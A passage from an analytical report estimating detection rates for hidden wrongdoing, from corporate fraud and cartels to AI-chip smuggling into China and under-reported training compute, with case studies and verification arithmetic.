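D × (1 − F(t)) / (1 − D × F(t))

| Time since start | Exposed, among cases that ever come to light | Exposed, among all schemes | Chance that a still-hidden scheme ever comes to light |
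|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 3 years | 88% | 44% | 11% |
| 5 years | 97% | 48% | 3% |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |

The lags in the second column would look the same whether *D* were 90% or 9%, so estimating *D* requires other information. Economists have tried to estimate it from a sudden burst of scrutiny, how long cartels last, and how often the same firms get caught twice.

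### Firms that lost their auditor

Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies when its client Enron collapsed in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who did not want to take on another Enron. Journalists and short sellers looking for the next scandal also knew to examine these companies.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treat this as a natural experiment. If Andersen's clients had cheated as often as other firms, and if the scrutiny exposed all their frauds, then

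D = share of other firms exposed / share of former Andersen clients exposed

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other firms, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, so it could not have deterred those frauds.

For example, about 14.4% of the former Andersen clients restated (corrected) their published accounts, compared with 4.9% of the other firms, not counting corrections of clerical errors. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 34%. The study's totals and ratios imply the following counts for its four measures.

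| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other firms | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud detected by an auditor | 7 | 14 | 29% |
| Restatement | 51 | 117 | 34% |
| Shareholder suit for securities fraud | 15 | 48 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement release | 13 | 46 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the top two rows most, because new auditors were well placed to find false accounts but not, for example, price fixing that a firm had failed to disclose. Pooling those two rows gives their best estimate of the detection rate, 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large firms were committing securities frauds that later came to light, so the share including undetected frauds would be about 10%. In a 2014 draft, they put the detection rate at a quarter and the share of firms committing fraud at one in seven.

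The result depends heavily on the two assumptions. Without them, the formula becomes

D = R × k × s

where *R* is the observed ratio, *k* is how many times as often Andersen's clients cheated, and *s* is the share of their frauds that the scrutiny exposed. The study sets *k* and *s* to 1. If Andersen's clients had cheated one and a half times as often as other firms, an *R* of 33% would mean a detection rate of about 50%. If the scrutiny had exposed only 80% of their frauds, it would mean about 26%.

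The evidence that both groups cheated equally often is fairly good. Dyck and colleagues compared them on eight measures for 1998–2000, before the scandal, and Andersen's clients showed no more signs of misconduct after adjusting for size, debt, profitability and industry. Half of the measures count only misconduct that was caught, so they could miss extra fraud among a lax auditor's clients. But the other half estimate the likelihood of manipulation from the accounts themselves, and they showed no excess either. Andersen had more utilities and fewer banks among its clients, but dropping particular industries or regions changed the estimates little. For 2004–2006, when the suspicion had presumably faded, Dyck and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in how often misconduct surfaced.

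The scrutiny of Andersen's former clients was probably incomplete. According to research that Dyck and colleagues cite, about a quarter of them kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another audit firm. Enron also made people more suspicious in general, which would have raised detection at companies Andersen had not audited. Both effects make the measured detection rate too high, so the study presents its estimate of a third as an upper limit.

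However, the study counts a fraud as undetected if it came to light after 2003. A third exposed in 25 months corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.19 a year, and if that rate had continued, most of the remaining frauds would eventually have come out. The figures for 2004–2006 are some evidence that the rate did not continue. If the other firms had still had a large backlog of old frauds, they should have been exposed noticeably more often than the former Andersen clients, but they were not. Even so, one-third is a safer estimate of the share of frauds that normal scrutiny finds within a couple of years than of the share it ever finds.

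### The birth and death of cartels

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated their 13 to 17% yearly chance of detection by modelling how American cartels form and end. They assumed that new cartels form at random, at an average rate of θ a year, and that each existing cartel ends at a constant rate λ. The average cartel then lasts 1/λ years, and once cartels form as fast as they end, about θ/λ exist at any time. A large share of short cartels indicates a high λ.

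*Probability of cartel detection in Spain* applies the model to 70 cartels that the Spanish authority dealt with between 2011 and 2018. They lasted 9.4 years on average, which gives a λ of about 0.107 a year. A new one formed every 190 days, so θ was 1.92 a year. Dividing θ by λ gives about 18 cartels in existence at any time.

But the model assumes that cartels end only when the authority detects them, so it assumes a detection rate of 100%. The 18 are cartels that the authority would eventually catch, and the model puts no limit on how many others escaped.

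The yearly chance is an upper limit because, as the previous section explained, some cartels collapse without help from the authorities. If *m* is the yearly chance that a cartel ends for any reason and *d* is the yearly chance of discovery, Harrington and Wei show that the share never discovered is

1 − d/m

This assumes that all cartels face the same risks and that one that has just collapsed is as easy to discover as an active one. If *m* is 15%, the possibilities are these:

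| Yearly chance of discovery | Share of cartels never discovered |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 5.6% | 63% |
| 1% | 93% |

All four rows would produce the same durations among discovered cartels, so an analyst can't determine which row is right from duration data alone. Harrington and Wei found that lawyers and scholars had overlooked this. A brief to a US appeals court cited estimates of this kind as evidence that more than two thirds of conspiracies go undetected. One legal article mistook the 13 to 17% yearly chance of discovery for the share of cartels that are ever detected. At 15% a year, 80% of cartels would be discovered within ten years if none collapsed first.

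Another reason Bryant and Eckard gave for treating their figure as a maximum is that conspiracies that escape detection probably last at least as long as those that get caught. This is plausible but not certain, since unstable cartels often escape detection too.

Later European estimates are similar. Combe and colleagues got 13%, the Spanish study got 10.7%, and Merino Troncoso's *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation of Detection Probabilities* (2021) got around 15% for cartels discovered between 2011 and 2016. Their agreement offers limited reassurance because all three used Bryant and Eckard's method, which cannot separate a cartel's discovery from its collapse.

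### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, then the first batch was probably about 30% of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two lists of offenders. If *a* and *b* are the lengths of the lists and *c* is the number of names on both, the estimated total is

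N = a × b / c

Suppose a regulator has found 60 firms that made false declarations, journalists have found 40, and 12 firms are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The two lists contain 88 different firms, so 112 remain unknown and the detection rate so far is 44%.

This requires that the population does not change between the two lists, that every firm has the same chance of appearing on a given list, and that the lists are independent. Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If being on the regulator's list multiplies a firm's chance of being on the journalists' list by *r*, the formula gives the true total divided by *r*. In the table, the true total is always 200.

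| *r* | Firms on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated share still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 400 | 77% |
| 1 | 12 | 200 | 56% |
| 2 | 24 | 100 | 24% |

In practice *r* is likely to be above 1, because journalists read regulators' announcements and regulators read newspapers. This inflates the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate of hidden cases too low. For example, if someone leaked American intelligence about Natanz to the Iranian exiles, as Lewis suspects, the site would appear on both the exiles' list and the American one, but the match would be no evidence of how many sites both had missed. The estimate is too high when investigators avoid cases that somebody else is already pursuing.

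Lists can also be dependent even if their compilers never communicate. Suppose 100 firms are careless and have a 50% chance of appearing on each list, while another 100 are careful and have a 5% chance. Each list will have about 55 names, with about 25 in common, nearly all of them careless firms. The formula gives a total of about 120 instead of 200. The estimate also leaves out any firms that nobody could catch.

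Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied a more elaborate version to European cartels, treating each year's enforcement by the European Commission as a new list. The data covered 492 firms caught between 1984 and 2005, including 94 repeat offenders. The model has two main unknowns: the chance *p* that the Commission catches a firm in a given year, and the chance that the firm survives to the next year. A firm survives if it could still be caught again, so a firm that gives up collusion for good does not survive.

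For example, consider a firm that the Commission caught in the first and third of four years. Ormosi estimated the chance of survival at 29% in the year after a capture and 88% in other years. If *p* is 15%, the probability of this history, given the first capture, is

0.29 × 0.85 × 0.88 × 0.15 × (0.71 + 0.29 × 0.85) ≈ 3%

The firm survives into the second year (0.29) and escapes (0.85), then survives into the third (0.88) and gets caught (0.15). The brackets cover its absence in the fourth year, either because it had dropped out or because it survived and escaped. The estimated values are those that make the histories of all 492 firms most probable together.

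The yearly chance of capture was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. Ormosi's data for the version published in 2014 covered 588 firms and ran to 2009, and according to the Spanish study the chance was still usually between 10% and 20%.

The method allows detection to change from year to year, but its estimates describe only firms that the Commission has caught at least once, because each history begins with a firm's first capture. Ormosi treats the estimates as an upper limit on the detection rate for all cartel firms, on the reasonable assumption that firms never caught are harder to catch. The paper's abstract says that less than a fifth of all cartels are discovered, but the estimates are yearly chances, and the chance of discovery over a cartel's whole life would be higher. Members of a cartel also tend to get caught together, which violates the method's assumption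 that firms are caught independently. Ormosi tested for the resulting excess variation, found it tolerable, and widened the margins of error to allow for it.

### Secret state programmes

None of these methods works well for secret weapons programmes. There are too few programmes for a reliable estimate, intelligence services do not publish their lists, and those lists would not be independent because allies share information. No scandal has ever forced a large and arbitrary group of states to open their laboratories. Analysts therefore have to assume a detection rate, as they do for smuggled AI chips.

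For nuclear weapons, the detection rate is arguably high, at least for programmes that succeed. A successful programme must enrich uranium or separate plutonium, usually for years, with large plants, foreign purchases and thousands of workers. If the state tests a weapon underground, seismometers in other countries can record the explosion. The state may also want its enemies to know about the weapon, since it can't deter them if it stays secret. An arsenal that lasts for decades also gives outsiders many chances to discover it. Even a 10% chance of exposure each year amounts to a 96% chance over 30 years. The count of ten states known to have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, is not evidence of a high detection rate, because it leaves out any state that was never detected.

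Cases in which outsiders gained unusual access provide a partial check on how many were never found. After the 1991 war, inspectors in Iraq found an enrichment programme that ordinary safeguards had missed for nine years, but Iraq had not yet built a bomb. South Africa had built six bombs, but foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since 1977. Neither case revealed a finished arsenal that nobody had suspected. However, two countries are far too few to estimate a rate, and they were not chosen at random.

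If the argument is right, the absence of public evidence is informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain state has a programme. If such programmes have a 95% chance of being known by now, the absence of evidence lowers the analyst's estimate to about 0.6%. If they have only a 30% chance, the estimate falls only to about 7%. The absence of evidence is therefore strong evidence against a large, mature programme but weak evidence against a small or recent one.

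It is also weak evidence about programmes that stopped early. A state that abandons its work has no weapon to test or use as a threat, and its buildings and staff can return to civilian use. Outsiders learned of Iraq's 1990 crash programme to build a bomb from safeguarded uranium only because Hussein Kamel defected five years later. South Africa had already dismantled its bombs when De Klerk announced them, and a different president might have said nothing. Even for successful programmes, the argument implies only that they become known eventually, and South Africa's took about 13 years to become known.

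The argument is weakest for biological weapons. Making them requires no rare material like enriched uranium, uses equipment that also makes vaccines, and can be done in ordinary laboratories without a test that other countries could detect. Even after the accident at Sverdlovsk, Western intelligence underestimated the huge Soviet programme until Pasechnik defected. A state with a few dozen scientists and no accident could have started and ended a programme without outsiders learning of it.

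## How smuggled AI chips have been uncovered

Smuggling cases are the closest thing to a record of hidden AI compute. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it normally refuses to grant one. Some Chinese buyers still get the chips through brokers and front companies that lie about where the chips are going.

Smugglers hide where chips are and who has them, while a developer that under-reports the compute used in a training run hides what it did with chips whose location may be known. The duty to tell the truth also falls on different people. An exporter and its customer must tell the American authorities who will use the chips. But selling restricted chips inside China is legal, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. The developer at the end of the chain may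 therefore have made no declaration at all. Smuggling cases are evidence of how outsiders find missing hardware, but much weaker evidence of how they would find an unreported run in a registered data centre.

Besides using smuggled chips, Chinese developers can rent chips in other countries, which American law generally allows. Epoch AI's figures exclude rented chips.

### Counting chips at both ends

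Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI compute in China. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer, so Epoch AI estimates the flow separately at both points.

The diversion route starts from cases alleged in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025.

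| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Li Ming | About 5,600 | About 5,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | About 13,000 | About 13,000 |

Together, the cases involve about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for 90% of that. Both involve many of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each of which counts as roughly 2.5 H100s.

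Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore discounts the reports by about 20% overall. It makes further allowances for the two largest cases, counting between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

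The resale-based estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and reporters for the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. As a rough illustration, 75 sellers that each sold 1,600 chips a year would sell 120,000 in total. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which is the study's central assumption, about 146,000 chips are smuggled each year. The full model varies all these numbers and gives a cumulative median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

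To combine the routes, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random value from each and takes a weighted average that favors diversion. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long tail of high values and a very high draw from either one pulls the average up. Averaging also narrows the interval, since extreme draws from both routes seldom coincide. The narrower interval is reasonable only if the errors in the two routes are independent. They may not be, because a company that quietly arranged its own imports could escape both prosecutors and reporters.

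Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, though its model gives a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

### How much depends on the detection rate

In the study, Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggled compute has been uncovered. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80% for this rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%. Estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced the choice, according to another footnote. Epoch AI considers these better guides than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. It also expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments that nobody intercepted.

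A median of 530,000 at a detection rate of 25% implies that about 130,000 H100-equivalents were both detected and real. Dividing that number by other detection rates gives the approximate medians in the middle column below. The last column assumes that all 280,000 alleged H100-equivalents were real.

| Detection rate | Total, with allegations discounted | Total, with allegations at face value |
|---|---|---|
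| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 530,000 | 1.1 million |
| 33% | 400,000 | 850,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 | 350,000 |

The conflict between 60% and 80% moves the low end by only about 50,000, while going from 25% to 10% adds almost 800,000.

Neither borrowed rate fits well. The corporate-fraud figure is the share of cheating firms that are caught, but Epoch AI needs the share of smuggled chips that are detected. If investigators find one scheme that moved 100,000 chips and miss nine that moved 5,000 each, they have found 10% of the schemes but 69% of the chips. Two cases account for 90% of the known total, so the share of chips detected could be much higher than the share of schemes. The detection rate could also be lower than the borrowed figures, because a scheme from late 2025 had only a few months to surface before Epoch AI published its estimate in April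 2026, and the corporate-fraud figure was itself an upper limit. Epoch AI concedes that there is not enough evidence to determine which rate is right.

### The earlier estimate for 2024

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, order large volumes directly from server makers, and send some of the chips on to China.

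Epoch AI compares the two estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| 2024 only | CNAS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |

Epoch AI's median estimate is 24% higher in chips but 54% higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that fewer of the chips were A100s, an older and weaker model. Any estimate of hidden compute based on a chip count depends on the assumed mix of models, and this problem became worse in 2025 as Blackwells replaced H100s.

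The agreement between the two estimates on chips is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI took its 2024 assumptions about sellers and their volumes largely from CNAS, and a mistake there would appear in both. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities that sellers gave implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

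### Supermicro's dummy servers

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people: Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. Supermicro is not a defendant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That company posed as the final user, had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes, and sent many of them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

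AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment dates the start to around October 2023. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg article, gives the fullest account of what happened next:

| Date | Event, as alleged |
|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | The customer's orders bring Supermicro nearly $100 million in the quarter |
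| October 2024 | Supermicro's compliance staff audit the customer and pause shipments |
| April 2025 | They pause shipments again, then quickly lift the hold |
| August 2025 | They order another review, and the smugglers prepare dummy servers for it |
| Several days later | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, requests a hold on all shipments |

The compliance staff raised the first alarm because a little-known customer was suddenly buying a great deal. They had already stopped shipments twice when the $510 million of servers left. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors allege in the indictment that Liaw and the Taiwan manager worked to get the holds removed. They also allege that the manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases,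 so that the customer would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

The smugglers staged thousands of dummies, which were non-working copies of the servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. They evidently expected inspectors to read the labels but not switch the machines on. An inspector who did only that would have been relying on evidence the suspects had prepared, as SEC staff did when they accepted trading records from Madoff himself. But surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded the two men moving the labels.

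It is unclear who uncovered the scheme, because what prompted BIS to intervene is not public. The agency may have acted on the company's doubts, a tip or intelligence. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that the compliance department had apparently not detected the scheme. That seems right if detection means recognising the servers as smuggled, but the staff had noticed the pattern ten months before BIS intervened. A coder should therefore enter "unknown" for who noticed and record the compliance staff as a possible first sign.

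If BIS had specific evidence when it requested the hold in August 2025, detection took about 22 months. The public learned of the scheme seven months after that request. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, which confirms at least his part. Liaw and the manager have pleaded not guilty, and *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial will not start before March 2027.

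Bloomberg's unnamed sources identified the customer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and Alibaba as one of several final buyers. The US authorities had not publicly accused either company, and Alibaba denied any involvement. Commercial import records showed OBON's purchases falling steeply around the first hold and climbing again in April and May 2025. Outsiders trying to detect smuggling could have bought those records, but they would have shown only that servers entered Thailand, not whether they left.

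### Megaspeed's missing chips

The Megaspeed case rests on comparing the chips a company imported with those found at its sites, much as nuclear inspectors compare records of nuclear material with what is present. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that took its present name in 2023 and joined Nvidia's partner programme that November. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath show that it had imported around 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. Epoch AI's table lists the difference of 50,000.

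This gap is too large to be measurement error, but it can have innocent causes, such as chips in transit, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that US workers found some of Megaspeed's orders still in their boxes at a Malaysian technology park. Boxed chips use no power, so they would look suspicious in a comparison with a data centre's power use even if nobody had smuggled anything.

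American officials appear to have made a similar comparison and, according to Tom's Hardware, noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold. The News' *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports that US authorities have been investigating the company since 2024, and that American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the same month.

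Two and a half years into the investigation, investigators have not publicly established where the chips are. ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Megaspeed sent some servers on to a technology company in Shanghai. But Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that any had left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed maintains that its business is lawful, and in November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would take a full inventory of its chips. The US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist the same month. The listing restricts its purchases, but no court has found that it diverted anything, so there is no confirmation date to record.

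The company's filings had changed as abruptly as its imports. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). An honest young cloud company could show the same jump, so this was only a reason to count Megaspeed's chips.

### A tip in Singapore and dies in Huawei's processors

An anonymous tip exposed another network. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister said that someone had alerted the authorities to servers leaving for Malaysia, and that the tip had not come from a foreign government, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that his government did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Prosecutors, who had charged three people in February 2025, accuse companies in the Aperia group, among others, of misleading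 suppliers about who would use the servers. Two other companies bought 917 of the servers from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025.

The tipster in Singapore's case may have been an employee, a competitor or someone at a shipping company, but the case is still the best sign that people who see the goods will sometimes report them. In the Supermicro case, by contrast, several insiders allegedly helped conceal the smuggling. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) relays a report that Taiwan indicted nine people that August for forging documents, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees.

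In 2024 a firm that takes electronics apart exposed a different way around the controls when it found dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside Huawei's AI processors. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and its construction can show who made it. This route did not require smuggling Nvidia products, so CNAS counts Huawei's TSMC-made chips as a separate source of Chinese compute. By October 2024 TSMC had told the US government about a possible violation, and CNAS reported in 2025 that the company was under investigation.

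Anyone who can buy a processor can repeat such a test, and the maker cannot remove the evidence without changing the product. But like the isotopes in North Korea's dust, a die can prove origin but not quantity. Investigators would need TSMC's production and shipping records to learn how many dies Huawei received.

| | Supermicro | Megaspeed | Aperia | Huawei's dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Unknown | Regulator, probably | Unknown (anonymous tip) | Outside researchers |
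| Evidence | Unknown, possibly sales records | Imports compared with data-centre capacity | Unknown | Physical trace |
| Start | October 2023 | Unknown, 2023 at the earliest | May 2024 or earlier | Unknown |
| First sign | October 2024, weak | 2024 | Unknown | 2024 |
| Exposure | August 2025 | 2024 to October 2025 | By February 2025 | By October 2024 |
| Confirmation | October 2026, for one defendant | – | – | – |
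| Detection lag | About 22 months | At most about 2.5 years | About 9 months | Unknown |

These lags are much shorter than the 9-year median of the historical cases, but the controls date only from 2022, so longer lags have not had time to appear.

### Smugglers who are easy to find

In the two largest cases, the suspicious fact was that a customer bought more chips than it could plausibly use. Inspections alone worked less well because smugglers could prepare for them. These two cases give some support for comparing a customer's purchases with its capacity, but investigators were unusually well placed to find them. American prosecutors can most easily reach a scheme that buys from an American manufacturer and pays through New York banks, as the one at Supermicro allegedly did. A network that bought second-hand chips from owners abroad would leave them much less evidence.

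Reporters have a similar bias because they find sellers who want customers. Several cases in Epoch AI's list, including those of two brokers known only as William and Mike, come from such reporting. Public documents lead to the least secretive buyers. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. By comparison, Epoch AI's central estimate for all of 2025 is 280,000 chips.

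In a closed network, a large company sets up its own front abroad and ships the chips to itself, so it never needs to advertise them. Epoch AI allows for such networks by assuming that 82% of smuggled chips pass through brokers and other sellers. It bases this figure partly on the fact that every known diversion used a middleman, but those cases may have been detected because they used middlemen. Suppose half of all smuggled chips move through open markets and half through closed networks, and investigators discover 40% of the first group and 5% of the second. Open markets would then account for 89% of the chips they know about. If brokers and other sellers handled 50% of smuggled chips instead of 82%, the resale estimate would rise from 700,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.1 million.

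## Which channels would catch underreported AI compute, and how soon

A developer that under-reports its compute, unlike a chip smuggler, deceives an AI regulator, and so far few regulators ask for the figure.

### Who has to report compute

The European Union imposes the clearest reporting duty. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also record the model's training compute, training time and energy consumption, and give the record to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that supply incorrect or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

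The Commission still has to take most compute figures on trust. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model, but it has no meters in data centres. The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate compute by any method they believe to be accurate to within 30%.

American law requires less. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but not to state how much compute they used. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models trained with a similar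 amount of compute. A developer that wrongly placed itself below such a threshold could file nothing.

By December 2026 no false report of training compute seems to have become public. That is weak evidence of honesty, because the Commission's power to fine was only four months old and outsiders can't see the figures that developers give it.

An undeclared cluster would break even fewer rules. Biden's order covered clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, and no federal reporting duty has replaced it. Unless they had lied to obtain the chips, someone who secretly built such a cluster today would be in roughly the same position as Iran in August 2002, when Natanz was exposed before Iran was required to declare it. Undeclared clusters therefore matter mainly for future agreements. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a hypothetical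 agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute a developer uses for training among the claims that an international system might verify.

### One training run, hidden in two ways

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, at 40% of their peak speed:

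100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

In the first scenario, the developer declares the run but reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American thresholds. In the second, a firm or state does the same run on an undeclared cluster.

A developer that understates its total compute has to make that total fit the rest of its records. Unless it leaves out part of the training, it must also misstate at least one of the quantities below.

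| Quantity | True value | Value that would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP | Who else knows the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | About 29,000 | Chip supplier, owner of the data centre |
| Days | 90 | About 26 | Data-centre operators, cloud provider |
| Share of peak speed | 40% | About 12% | Engineers who ran the training |

Outsiders hold records of the first two quantities, but the third is recorded mainly in the developer's own logs. Still, any specialist would find 12% oddly low for an expensive run.

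How hard it is to find an undeclared cluster depends on its size. An H100 draws up to 700 watts on its own, or about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, network and cooling.

| Compute used in 90 days | H100s at 40% of peak | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 3,200 | About 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 32,000 | About 45 megawatts |
| 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | About 140 megawatts |

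The largest of these needs about as much power as the transformers at Tarmiya in Iraq could supply. A 4.5-megawatt site looks more like an ordinary factory, but it could train a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so each year the same training run draws less power and leaves less to detect.

### What power use and satellite images can establish

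A regulator with the electricity records for the 140-megawatt site could calculate the most computation its chips could have performed. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Large training runs seldom exceed half of peak speed by much, so about 4 × 10^26 FLOP is a more realistic maximum. Chips can run roughly twice as fast with less precise numbers, so the regulator would also need to know what numerical precision the developer used.

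This limit can only disprove a claim that exceeds what the site could do, and the under-reporter's figure of 9 × 10^25 FLOP is well below it. To catch the under-reporting, the regulator has to account for the remaining 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer can say that the chips were serving customers, running experiments or standing idle, and total power use can't show which model they were working on.

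The problem resembles the accounts for nuclear material:

unexplained compute = estimated total − declared training − other verified uses

Suppose the regulator can estimate the site's total with a standard error of 10%, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The alarm threshold would then be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator has independently checked all the other uses, the missing 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP would almost certainly raise an alarm. But if the regulator relies on the developer's records for those uses, the developer can invent enough customer traffic to account for the missing compute, much as a dishonest plant operator can falsify the closing stock.

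Small runs at large sites would usually go undetected even if the operator accounted honestly for all other compute. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP is only 3% of this site's total, and it would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% when nothing is missing to about 9%.

Satellite images can similarly show a new building, its substation and its cooling equipment, from which analysts can estimate its maximum power. Baker and colleagues treat images and open-source information as supplements to stronger methods of verification. That seems right for a run whose compute is underreported, because the data centre's location is already known. Images are more useful for finding an undeclared cluster, because the building's existence may be secret.

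### Can outsiders still estimate a closed model's compute?

Outside researchers usually start from a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters (the learned numbers it uses for each token, or fragment of text) and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. DeepSeek also reported 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage of training, which would mean the chips ran at about 34% of their peak speed (counted as 10^15 operations per second), a believable figure. Anyone could confirm the parameter count because the model was public, but the token count and chip-hours were known only from DeepSeek's report, and they excluded earlier experiments.

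Developers of the leading closed models generally publish none of these numbers. Researchers can guess the number of active parameters from a model's speed and price, and the number of training tokens from earlier models. If the first guess could be off by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the compute estimate could be off by a factor of about 3.7. An estimate of 3.1 × 10^26 would then have a range of 8 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^27, which includes the false declaration of 9 × 10^25.

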